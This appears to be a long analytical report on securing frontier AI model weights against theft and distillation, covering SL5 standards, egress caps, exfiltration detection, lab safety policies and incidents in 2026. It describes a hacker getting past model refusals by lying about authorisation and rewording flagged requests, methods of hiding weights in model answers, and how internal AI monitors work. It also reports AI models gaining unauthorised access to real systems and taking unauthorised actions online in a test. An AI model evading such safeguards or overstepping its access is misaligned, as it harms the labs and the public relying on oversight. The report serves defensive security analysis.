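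Early access seems to help the companies that get it. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, after getting Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months. Mediafax reproduces a post about a study of 13 American companies in Glasswing. The 13 disclosed about 120 percent more flaws when compared with 267 Chinese technology companies, which Anthropic doesn't admit, and about 40 percent more when compared with 26 large companies outside China. The second comparison is fairer because those companies are more similar to the 13, but Anthropic chose the participants and may have picked ones that were about to improve anyway. The study also counts disclosed flaws, which is weak evidence of how quickly users installed the fixes.

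These programmes do not fully control who uses capable models. Contractors reached Mythos Preview without permission, and attackers can also use capable models through ordinary paid accounts. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The security group OALABS Research obtained his working files. He told the models that his targets had authorised the attacks, and in more than 1,000 sessions the two models together flagged ten violations. Each time, he reworded the request less aggressively and continued.

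He wasn't using a restricted model, and a registration check might well have stopped him. His case shows that refusals give a lab little protection once it sells a model to the public.

Approved defenders can also lose their access. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone, and companies and governments in allied countries lost them without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest open-weight models as one hedge against this. The danger to an American lab is indirect, because a foreign supplier that relied on the model would suddenly have weaker defences.

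### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation can shorten the defenders' head start without a break-in. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, few enough that many of the accounts could pass as busy customers.

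It is difficult to prove that a particular model came from such a campaign. The security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai didn't respond to Axios' questions. Similar abilities alone don't prove distillation, because two developers can reach the same score independently.

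Stealing a model's weights gives an attacker much more than distilling the model does. A distilled model learns only from the topics the copier asked about, and only as well as its design and training allow. The copier also has to pay for that training. A thief immediately gets every ability of the original, including those nobody has thought to ask about, and can remove the refusals that would have kept some answers from a copier.

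Distillation also requires access to the model, so if a lab keeps a model to itself for six months, distillers have to wait six months, while a thief inside the lab's network doesn't. Restricting access therefore slows distillation more than it prevents theft, and may even make theft more attractive by removing the easier alternative.

A White House memo of 23 April 2026 claimed that models made by unauthorised distillation do not match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this was true a few months earlier but no longer always holds, and gives the hacking ability of GLM-5.1 as a counterexample. Both claims can be true, because a developer can combine copied answers with its own training and overtake the original in one field while remaining behind in most others. This should worry labs, because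 an attacker only needs a model that is good at hacking.

### What a lab can do in six months

Searching for flaws takes only a small part of the time defenders have the better model. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity. Repairs take longer, and structural changes take longer still. The table compares examples from earlier in the report with a lag of four to seven months.

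| Work | Time needed | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week search of Firefox with Opus 4.6 | 2 weeks | Yes |
| Cloudflare's repairs to one program of about 30,000 lines | Up to 20 days | Yes, though a lab has many programs |
| A repaired version of curl after a serious report | 29 days | Yes, before users install it |
| Switching on SL5 protection that a lab has already prepared | 6 months, as a target | Only just |
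| Building SL5 protection from the start | Years | No |

Suppose a lab begins a two-year redesign of its network on the day it finishes a model, and open models stay six months behind closed ones. When the redesign is finished, attackers have an open model equivalent to a closed model released 18 months after the redesign began. If task lengths kept doubling every 4.7 months, that model could handle hacking tasks about 14 times as long as the lab's original model could (2^(18/4.7)). The lab has to plan for attackers with that model, and would badly underestimate them if it tested its plans only against the best model available when it started.

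The head start is also much shorter for a flaw once its fix is public. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it turned eight of them into working exploits without human help. It also built eight exploits from 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public, and these gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Open models can now do some of this work too. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before the finished update reaches users, and Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could build one-click exploits for six releases in that interval, at roughly $1,000 each. A lab that takes a month to install a supplier's update can't count on any head start against attackers who read the patch the day it comes out.

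Z.ai gave defenders some warning. In August 2026 it announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners tested the model during the delay. Two weeks is enough to search for flaws and fix the most urgent ones, but many of the open-source projects that labs depend on would barely have confirmed the flaws reported to them.

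### Does restricting access help defenders more than attackers?

Supporters of restricted access argue that even a short delay is valuable. *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, from the newsletter Interconnects, opposes a general ban on open models but calls a 6-to-18-month delay before they catch up "a total blessing". Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. If he is right, giving both sides the same model on the same day helps the gang first.

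Uren thinks that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". In his view, routine hacking no longer needs the best models, and nobody can distinguish an authorised test from a crime without knowing what the user intends. He wants governments to prepare for a world in which anyone can run a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. His argument is persuasive about the long run, but weaker as a reason to stop delaying bad actors' access in the meantime, because the delay gives governments some time to prepare.

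A better objection is that restrictions hold back defenders more than attackers. A determined attacker can use an open model, lie to a commercial one or work for a state that has its own, while an honest defender has to wait for approval. In July, for example, commercial models refused to help Hugging Face, which used a Chinese model instead. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) points out that a US ban on Chinese models would have removed that option. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, also argues that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more.

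As with the refusals in July, a leading lab suffers less than its suppliers and the maintainers of the open-source code it runs, because it can use its own model freely. The blog jyn.dev argues that after the release of GLM-5.3's smaller version, Glasswing and Daybreak are running out of time, and that installing the fixes is now the hard part.

### When one theft makes the next one easier

A stolen model could help the thief carry out the next theft. The copy would be as good at finding security flaws as the model the lab uses for defense, but it would have no safeguards and nobody would monitor its use. The thief could use it to look for flaws in the systems of the lab's suppliers and rival labs, or in any internal code stolen with the weights.

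Running the model would not be a serious obstacle for a state. The newsletter Interconnects guesses that a model the size of Mythos Preview would need on the order of 100 high-end Nvidia chips, which would cost about $10,000 a day. It warns against relying on these numbers, but even if the cost were ten times higher, a month of use would cost $3 million. A small criminal group might struggle to pay that, or to find a company willing to rent it the chips without asking what they were for.

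How much this feedback matters depends on how far the stolen model improves the thief's chances. Suppose a thief has a 10 percent chance of stealing each new generation of a lab's models if it missed the previous one. If holding the previous generation raises the chance to 30 percent, the thief gets about 12.5 percent of generations in the long run, hardly more than without the feedback. If it raises the chance to 80 percent, the thief gets a third of them. (With chances p after a failure and q after a success, the long-run share is p/(1 − q + p).)

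The effect may be smaller because the lab will be defending itself with a newer model by the next attempt. If it noticed the first theft, it will have closed the route the intruder used, and probably others. A model is also of little use for bribing an employee or planting a device. The effect would be larger if the intruder kept stolen logins or a hidden way back in, because they could then use the stolen model from inside the network.

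An unnoticed theft is worse for a lab's planning than an open release. When Z.ai publishes a model, every security team can see when it came out and speed up its patching. After an unnoticed theft, the lab would keep scheduling patches as if it had months left, while the thief was already using the same model to search for the same flaws.

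## Which routes to the weights AI labour can close

A lab may have only four to seven months before attackers can use a model as good at hacking as its own, so it matters which defences it can finish in that time. AI agents can rewrite a faulty program overnight, but they can't put up a shielded building or manufacture a chip. The table groups the main routes to the weights by the kind of work needed to close them. The grouping is rough because no lab has yet closed them all and recorded how long the work took.

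| Route | What AI labour can speed up | What it can't hurry much |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | Finding flaws, writing and testing repairs | Suppliers' releases, installation during training runs |
| Stolen credentials | Finding exposed keys, removing unneeded access | Staff accepting more awkward ways of working |
| Insiders | Reading activity records, writing narrow permissions | Interviews, background checks, help from government |
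| Suppliers | Checking code and contracts | Suppliers' cooperation, second sources for scarce parts |
| Chips and firmware | Checking designs and the programs that run on chips | Design cycles, manufacturing, replacing old chips |
| Physical access | Planning, reading alarm records | Construction, guards, searches |

### Software, logins and permissions

AI helps defenders most against software flaws and stolen credentials, because the fix is usually more software or a better setting. Cloudflare already deploys urgent fixes to its live systems within five days, most of which is spent on human review and gradual release.

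AI can also test whether a defence works. Anthropic compared an automated attacker with people it pays through a bug bounty to get past the filters that block help with biological weapons. The automated attacker matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons, and took one or two days where the bounties had taken weeks or months. Anthropic ran this comparison itself, and the filters protect a model's answers, not its weights. But a lab could attack its own login rules and network settings in a similar way.

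Account settings can do a lot to limit the use of stolen credentials. Anthropic makes holders of privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour. In one attack, criminals used a stolen developer token to take over a company's cloud systems in about three hours. An hourly limit would have interrupted them at least twice unless they had found fresh credentials along the way. AI can look for accounts without such a limit and work out which programs would break if the lab imposed one.

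Insiders are a harder problem, and they now include AI agents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes an AI supervisor that looks for harmful actions by the company's coding agent. For more than 90 percent of employees, it checked at least a tenth of the agent's code changes and commands. It raised about 10,000 flags a week, which other models filtered and summarised. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. In one test, the supervisor caught 91 percent of 187 simulated attacks. People could hardly check this much activity without AI, but they read very little of it in full.

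### People, suppliers, chips and walls

A lab can use a monitor to track what employees do, but not to find out whether a job candidate works for a foreign intelligence service. Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of vetting in their draft SL5 standard. Candidates would fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. For the two highest levels, the lab would also interview them and their references. It would repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

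AI could compare such a form with public records in minutes. But it can't access the government's own files, and privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may limit how closely a lab can monitor its staff. Thiergart and colleagues think their scheme is the strongest feasible private version of a government clearance, but say labs may still need classified contracts or new laws to stop the attackers they have in mind.

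AI labour can also close only part of the route through suppliers. AI can read contracts and scan any code a supplier shares, but the draft requires physical inspection of critical hardware too, such as X-rays and electrical tests. A lab can't quickly find a second source for a chip that only one company makes. Training data is another supply, and an attacker can hide instructions or corrupted examples in it. Thiergart and colleagues want labs to hold outside data in a separate area until they have screened it, but they concede that the best available screening doesn't stop sophisticated attackers. More AI labour may speed up research on screening, but nobody can promise a breakthrough by a given date.

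The main problem with chips is that an intruder who controls the computer they are plugged into may be able to read the weights from their memory. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the protection against this depends partly on the computer's main processor, and commercial designs generally don't try to resist physical attacks. The draft requires the chip itself to refuse access, encrypt what it sends to other chips and run only signed code, which carries a digital seal showing who approved it. A lab has to ask for these features before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory, or wait for another generation of chips.

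AI could close part of this gap from the lab's side. An intruder might combine several operations, each of which the chip permits, into a sequence that leaks the weights. The chip's firmware could accept only approved sequences, but that requires the chipmaker's help. Alternatively, the lab could merge small operations into larger programs and verify that these can't leak anything, alone or together. This makes the programming more complicated, but AI is well suited to it because the work is tedious and the result can be checked.

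AI can help least with buildings. The draft calls for rooms with continuous walls, floors and ceilings, no windows unless safety rules require them, and entrances with interlocking doors. Machines that hold the weights go into shielded cabinets that weaken electromagnetic signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, so that nobody outside can read them. Two authorised people must be present whenever anyone is in the room. An AI can help draw up the plans, but the lab still has to find a site, build on it and hire people it trusts to work there.

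### The draft standard for SL5

These requirements come from version 0.1 of the standard, which appeared in spring 2026. The standard is meant mainly for labs close to automating AI research, and covers only the measures that take years to prepare. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as additions to the US government's standard catalogue of security controls, so that organisations already using the catalogue can see what is new.

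The design has two rings. The outer ring is an air-gapped network, with no connection to any outside network. It can join several buildings over encrypted lines, but each line needs at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. The inner ring consists of the Weight Enclaves, which contain only the machines that need direct access to the weights, for example to train a model or study its internal workings. The enclaves run only tested and signed code, and hardware limits how much data can leave them.

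This arrangement is meant to leave room for automated research. The model stays in an enclave, while the experiments it designs run on confined machines in the outer ring, where code doesn't need a full human review. To save capacity at the boundary, a lab could discard the model's intermediate reasoning, or have the model send out only a plan for less capable models to turn into code.

Research would still slow down. A researcher who studies a model's internals usually types a few lines, looks at the result and tries again. The draft bans interactive coding inside the enclaves, so each change has to go through testing and signing. If approval took a day and a study needed 20 changes, the researcher would spend 20 days waiting. If AI tested and reviewed each change in 15 minutes, the total wait would be five hours, but an attacker who could fool the AI reviewer could get malicious code signed.

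Training across several sites would suffer more. Each enclave has to fit in one building, and enclaves can't connect to each other directly over a network. Anything too large for the outgoing limit has to travel on encrypted drives, and AI labour would not speed up their delivery. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some kinds of training could synchronise once a day using these drives, but accept that training across distant sites may be infeasible.

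### RAND's list and the field-wide agenda

RAND's original SL5 list from 2024 also required an isolated network for the weights, along with eight independent layers of defence. The draft keeps the isolation but also protects research methods, training data and the model's outputs, and it aims to prevent sabotage as well as theft. In other ways it is much less complete than RAND's list, so a lab that did everything in the draft would still have work to do to reach SL5. The draft leaves most ordinary controls to later versions, gives no figure for the outgoing limit and doesn't settle whether private vetting can be good enough.

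More than 20 leaders and experts helped to rank the priorities for the whole field in the July 2026 agenda from Gekker and colleagues. A national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage came first in importance and better sharing of threat information came second, and both need governments. Within the top ten, AI labour should help most directly with secure code generation, which came fifth, and mathematical verification, which came ninth.

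Two of the ten priorities concern secure hardware. Confidential computing, ranked fourth, keeps data in a protected part of the hardware while a program uses it, so someone who controls the rest of the machine can't read it. A tamper-proof module made specially to hold weights is ranked eighth. But the six most cost-effective priorities in the same exercise include no hardware projects, perhaps because new hardware is expensive and slow to arrive.

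Anthropic has made a similar choice so far. Its *Previous goals*, an archive of past security targets, shows that in February 2026 the company was considering a study of confidential computing for every stage of a model's development. It then chose two other long-term projects, a small prototype of research under extreme security and a way to sign a model's outputs.

### Controls that don't have to recognise an attack

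A monitor must judge whether an action is malicious, and a clever enough attacker may mislead it. Some controls avoid this risk because they apply the same simple rule to everyone. This makes them attractive when attackers may soon have models as good as the lab's own.

One route to the weights is through an employee's account, and two-person authorisation makes that route harder to use. In 2025, Anthropic required an employee who wanted access to weights to log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expired automatically. If an attacker had a 10 percent chance of taking over any one employee's account, and the takeovers were independent, the chance of getting both accounts would be 1 percent. They may not be independent, since a flaw in the login system could expose both accounts at once. For this reason, the SL5 draft suggests splitting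 the secret key between two people, so that a forged approval isn't enough.

The second person also has to pay attention. Anthropic found that employees who approved its coding agent's commands were easy to mislead, probably because almost every command they saw was harmless. People may take more care with requests for weights, which are rarer and more serious, but a lab that asks for hundreds of approvals a day should expect its approvers to become inattentive too.

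Approved-software lists stop a computer from running any program that isn't on the list, including malware nobody has seen before. Anthropic uses these lists on employees' devices, though in 2025 it claimed only that they and its other device software blocked less sophisticated malware. An attacker can still exploit a flaw in an approved program. The SL5 draft also limits the enclaves to a small number of programs, which gives AI much less code to examine for such flaws.

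An isolated network removes the route from the internet. A lab still has to bring in code and data and let results out, and each of those crossings needs its own control. Few results have to leave the network for a research model that outsiders never use, but a commercial model sends answers to customers all day, which makes egress limits important.

### How long a theft takes under a cap

Over a connection of one gigabit a second, copying out a two-terabyte file (16 trillion bits) takes about 4.4 hours, which an intruder could fit into one night. Under the ten-gigabyte daily cap from the earlier example, the same theft takes 200 days. If the cap works, even an attacker with a much better model can't exceed it. The table shows how quickly the protection can shrink.

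| Conditions for stealing a two-terabyte model | Time |
|---|---|
| No cap, one gigabit a second | 4.4 hours |
| Ten gigabytes a day | 200 days |
| Same cap, weights compressed to a quarter | 50 days |
| Same cap, weights compressed to a tenth | 20 days |
| Ten exits, each with its own cap | 20 days |
| Ten such exits, weights compressed to a tenth | 2 days |
| One capped exit, but the attacker can use only 5 percent of the traffic | About 11 years |

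*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) estimates that compressing a model's weights can cut the time needed to steal them by multiple orders of magnitude. A thief may accept a slightly worse model in return, so a lab should set its cap on outbound data by the size of the smallest useful copy rather than the original file.

The cap also has to apply to the total data leaving through all exits. If an intruder controlled 10,000 servers and split the weights evenly among them, each would have to send only 200 megabytes, which takes 1.6 seconds at one gigabit a second. That is too little time for anyone to respond. AI could help a lab find forgotten connections. Anthropic says that introducing its limits forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems, and that this also improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

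Some of RAND's experts doubted that caps would work without harming legitimate use. For example, a lab whose models write 100 billion tokens a day for customers would send out 400 gigabytes a day at about four bytes per token, which is 40 times the cap. An attacker who could replace all of that traffic with pieces of the weights would get two terabytes out in five days.

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, which Greenblatt first published in 2024, describes a way to shrink that traffic. The lab keeps a weaker model, one whose theft it could tolerate, both inside and outside the protected data centre. The weaker model predicts what the stronger one will write. The data centre then has to send only enough information to correct the predictions, and the copy outside uses it to rebuild the full answer. Words that the weaker model rates as very likely take almost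 no data to send.

Greenblatt also expects that the best model's lifetime output will probably be no more than a few orders of magnitude larger than its weights, a gap that compression might close. A common rule for efficient training gives a model about 20 tokens of training text for each of its parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. A two-terabyte model might have a trillion parameters and train on 20 trillion tokens. If it wrote another 20 trillion for customers before its successor replaced it, that output would take up 80 terabytes as ordinary text, 40 times the size of the weights. If compression reached Greenblatt's optimistic figure of 0.1 bits per token, the output would take up 250 gigabytes. With outgoing data limited to that amount, an attacker couldn't send out the full weights even by replacing every answer the model ever gave.

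Greenblatt gave the idea a 25 percent chance of cheaply forcing attackers to break into the building and a 60 percent chance of being a useful extra defence, but stressed his own lack of security expertise. The biggest uncertainty is how much text a model produces. Agents that work for hours have probably increased that amount since 2024, though most of their intermediate reasoning does not have to leave the data centre.

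*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement, in which a weaker "gateway" model writes all the text that customers see. It sends questions to the most capable model, which replies with only a few bits each time. If each request needed ten bits, the capable model's answers to a billion requests would total only 1.25 gigabytes. Customers might get worse answers than if they used the stronger model directly, so a lab would probably use this arrangement only for its most dangerous models.

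### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

An attacker who controls the servers could hide pieces of the weights in real answers by slightly changing their wording. This is steganography, and a filter that looks for strange text can miss it because the answers still read normally. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) presents a check that doesn't depend on whether the text looks suspicious.

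A language model generates each token partly at random, but a number called a seed determines the randomness. Rerunning the model with the same seed and conversation should therefore produce nearly the same tokens. A separate, trusted server can check a finished answer by running the model over it and scoring how likely each token was under that seed. Tokens that an attacker changed to carry hidden data tend to score badly. The check takes less compute than writing the answer did, because a model can process existing text several times faster than it can produce new text.

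Small differences between machines also change some tokens, so an attacker can hide a little data among them. On a model with 30 billion parameters, Rinberg and colleagues cut the share of traffic that could carry hidden data to below 0.5 percent, which slows a theft at least 200-fold. Stealing a one-terabyte model from servers that send out about a terabyte a day would then take more than 200 days instead of one.

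The largest model tested is small by the standards of a leading lab, and the result holds only if the attacker can't reach the checking server. The method also fails if someone has trained the model itself to reveal its weights, because the checking server would expect the same output. It is still a promising complement to a cap, because it limits how much of the permitted traffic an attacker can use.

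By October 2026, Anthropic had built a similar prototype, which checks whether answers from its live service come from the intended weights. It was originally meant to catch intruders who tamper with a model after training. Anthropic also began to sign all its internal token traffic, which has so far exposed one rare and harmless fault. Anthropic hasn't said how much hidden data an attacker could get past the prototype.

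### What Anthropic has in place and what it plans

In May 2025, Anthropic reported more than 100 new security controls and described its egress limits as preliminary. It expected that it might eventually have to move weights to isolated networks. The February 2026 *Risk Report* lists ten notable controls.

| Control | What it makes harder |
|---|---|
| Limits on data leaving sensitive systems | Copying out the weights |
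| A second employee's approval for access to weights | Misuse of one account |
| Approved-software lists on staff devices | Running malicious programs |
| Physical login keys tied to the genuine website | Stealing passwords with fake login pages |
| Login to systems with weights only from approved devices | Using a stolen login elsewhere |
| Blocks on saving weights to outside storage | Leaving or creating stray copies |
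| Hourly login for privileged cloud accounts | Using a stolen session for long |
| Separate network sections | Moving from less sensitive systems to others |
| Central activity logs with automatic alerts | Staying unnoticed |
| Refusal of sensitive requests from unapproved locations | Using stolen tokens from outside |

These ten controls are mostly settings, software and procedures, and none needs a new building or a new kind of chip. A company can introduce them within months, and AI can help maintain them. Anthropic designed them to stop most attackers without state backing. It explicitly leaves out state programmes that target it specifically, about ten other groups with comparable resources, and insiders who can get access to the systems that process weights. These exclusions cover the attackers that most worry the pessimists.

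Brockman's August post on OpenAI's security is mostly about breaches in general, which makes it hard to compare how the two labs protect their weights.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it updated on 19 October 2026, sets out what should come next.

| Goal | Date | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Small prototype of research under extreme security | 30 September 2026, moved from 15 May | Broadly achieved, without matching physical security |
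| Prototype that checks which weights produced an answer | 30 September 2026 | Achieved |
| Central records of all critical development work, with AI looking for threats | 1 January 2027 | Under way |
| Most of a long list of security improvements, including the physical security of data centres | 1 July 2027 | Under way |
| Isolated environments for running models | "Near future" | Planned |

In May, after early discussions, the company was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, and it delayed the prototype to work on more immediate improvements. By October it had run workloads in prototype environments to measure the loss of productivity, and it planned to move some of its systems for running models into isolation. This fits RAND's August 2026 conclusion that finished models are easier to protect than research. It also mildly supports the optimists' view,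 since a lab tried a measure it had doubted and decided to take it further.

Anthropic thinks AI could plausibly fully automate the work of large, top-tier research teams, including AI research teams, as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but its broadest security goal isn't due until July.

### How much of the problem each view gets right

By a rough count, 15 of RAND's 38 attack routes are ordinary digital attacks on software, credentials and access controls, where the optimists are right that AI can do much of the defenders' work. Another 18 involve physical intrusion, suppliers, spies or special access to equipment and networks. Most of the delay in closing these comes from construction, manufacturing, vetting or government, which supports the pessimists. The remaining five are specific to AI and fall somewhere in between.

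Some routes are more dangerous than others, depending on who is attacking. Most criminals rely on stolen logins and unpatched software, so closing the 15 digital routes would remove most of the danger from criminals, but a leading intelligence agency could turn to the other 18.

Egress limits strengthen the optimists' case more than the count suggests, because the same cap on outgoing data applies to a bribed employee, a compromised supplier and a remote hacker if they try to send the weights over the network. A lab can introduce a cap without waiting for new chips, and even a skilled attacker can't get around it unless it has a flaw or the network has another exit. The main remaining route is to carry a copy out of the building, which searches and two-person rules make harder.

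A cap doesn't protect secrets as small as a training method, prevent sabotage, or stop an intruder from using the model on the lab's own computers. The pessimists' case is therefore much stronger for sabotage and theft of research methods than for bulk theft of weights.

People who expect attackers to gain first are right that software and procedural defences can arrive before physical ones. Labs can tighten settings and caps in months, but the buildings and chips in the SL5 draft are due in 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. If Anthropic's early date for automated research is right, labs will have to protect the models that do this research with software and procedures alone for at least a year.

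## Whether AI developers do the security work they could do

If labs have to rely on software and procedures for a year or more, their security will depend heavily on how much inconvenience they accept. Narrow permissions, second approvals and egress limits all take up researchers' time. AI labour can reduce that burden, but managers still have to impose the rules and researchers have to follow them. The labs' written policies let them do much less than they could. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted some expensive delays since July 2026, although outsiders can check few of the details.

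### What the policies promise

Most leading labs publish a policy specifying which model abilities require stronger security. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such policies in December 2025. Eleven of the policies covered the security of model weights, and eight gave conditions for halting development. The table compares three of the companies.

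| Policy | Ability that triggers protection | Promised protection | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Significant help with known chemical or biological weapons | At least its existing "ASL-3" protections | Some insiders, and states that target the company |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Replacing its research staff, or doubling the pace of AI progress | Long-term security projects, central records that AI searches for threats | No fixed security level |
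| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" ability in a dangerous field | Appropriate security controls during development | Which attackers the controls should stop |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "Critical" ability in a dangerous field | Safeguards during development, even for a model it never releases | What the safeguards are |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Dangerous levels of misuse | "Security Level 2+", against insiders and well-resourced groups without state backing | State attackers |
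| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Doing the work of any Google team that improves AI | Security Level 4 | The top-priority operations of leading states |

Anthropic used to promise more than it does now. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures kept the risk acceptable. Even then, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival reached the same abilities without equivalent protection. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

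Stronger security appears mostly in recommendations. Anthropic thinks that once AI can automate research, every developer should be able to argue that stealing its weights wouldn't help even state-backed groups cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require roughly RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4). But a lab at SL4 can probably stop only the standard operations of leading state groups, and a model that automates AI research would be an obvious target for a top-priority operation. SL4 may therefore be too low for this purpose.

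Anthropic promises to delay its own development if it has a clear lead with such a model, or if all its competitors with such models have strong protections and it doesn't. Neither promise applies if several labs are close together and a competitor is careless, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too.

The threshold for automated research is also high. Models must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI must plausibly have doubled the pace of progress. In July, Anthropic clarified that the second test isn't met if AI only offsets a slowdown that has other causes. A model could therefore be well worth stealing before it triggers any of these measures.

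### The insiders Anthropic left out

In May 2025, the month it announced its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers those protections were supposed to stop. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded any insider who was either sophisticated or state-compromised.

Anthropic gave two reasons. The first was that the protections were mainly meant to keep large numbers of people with basic training from getting help with weapons. Such people are more likely to get past a model's refusals than to steal the model, and because few employees could steal it, employees added little to that risk. The second was that, for AI research, Anthropic was more worried about AI systems sabotaging its work from inside than about theft.

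The first reason is fair for weapons that many amateurs might try to build. It is less convincing for a model that is valuable for hacking or research, because one capable thief is enough. The exclusion also covers more than disloyal staff, since an outsider who takes over an excluded employee's account may get the same access. Anthropic requires a second person to approve access to weights, which helps, but it doesn't claim to stop these attackers. For automated research, by contrast, it recommends controls that would restrain even the chief executive.

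### Policies that the models overtook

OpenAI's experience shows that a lab can reach a capability threshold before it has decided how to respond. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model has Critical hacking ability if, for example, it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out at the time that OpenAI hadn't specified its response to Critical abilities. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said it could no longer rule out that its Astra model had Critical hacking ability.

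Eleven days later, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The new version may close the gaps in the table. But OpenAI had sixteen months between the 2025 version and Astra to say what a Critical model would need, and it was developing that model throughout.

Google DeepMind raised its security standard before any comparable public emergency, in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026). The new level for misuse adds protection against insiders and better-funded criminals to RAND's SL2. The newsletter post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes this level but finds that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*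 reported that the September 2025 version reserved Security Level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. In April, DeepMind merged its rules on AI research with those on models that pursue unwanted goals.

On paper, DeepMind covers some insiders at a lower level than Anthropic does. But the labels are too vague to show which company's weights are safer, because a lab can count a bribed engineer as an insider threat without being able to stop one.

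### Four ordinary lapses

Known lapses at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that the labs have also neglected security work that needed no new technology. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about the company's technology. Anthropic had three lapses in spring 2026, which *Closing the AI Security Gap* takes as signs of weak basic security.

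It is hard to say what would have kept the hacker out of OpenAI's messages without knowing how they got in. Staff could have limited the damage by keeping the most sensitive technical details out of a general chat system. The AI of 2023 was probably too weak to watch the system as Shlegeris proposes, but a current model could at least notice an account that suddenly read far more than usual.

More care would probably have prevented two of Anthropic's lapses. A misconfigured content system made information about Mythos Preview public too early. A routine test that tried to open unpublished pages without logging in could have found the mistake. Anthropic also accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, which a check of the release files before publication might have caught. Simple scripts could run both checks. AI could run them too, and would be useful for thinking of others.

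Better AI might have helped most against the outsiders who gained access to Mythos Preview in April. They got in through a contractor's access on the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing. A model could have searched for the flaw that gave them a key, or flagged requests that didn't fit the contractor's work. The larger problem was that nobody noticed for weeks. More care in granting access would also have helped, since a contractor who labels data rarely needs access to the company's most restricted model.

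These cases support the optimists' claim that much of the remaining work is tedious and cheap. They also give some reason to doubt that labs will do it once AI makes it cheaper, because some of the missing checks were already cheap.

### What changed after July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face made the labs more willing to accept slower research, at least for a while. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI tightened isolation, network access and permissions across its research systems. The company also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. It restarted that run on 28 August, ten days after announcing these changes. Because the pause was short, the tighter permissions and the engineers OpenAI reportedly moved to security matter more in the long run, but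 they are harder for outsiders to track.

Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real systems in three cases, after an outside company misconfigured a test environment. In a separate test by AISI, the company's Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, called the incidents partly a failure of operational security. Anthropic planned an independent review with METR, halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

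By December, Anthropic had gone further. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, describes what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November:

- Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks.
- It was moving more than 100 extra employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety and security projects. Dozens had already moved.
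- It set up highly restricted groups of computers to train and run its most sensitive models, and plans to move more research into similar environments.
- It found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.
- With Claude's help, it is replacing some outside software with its own.

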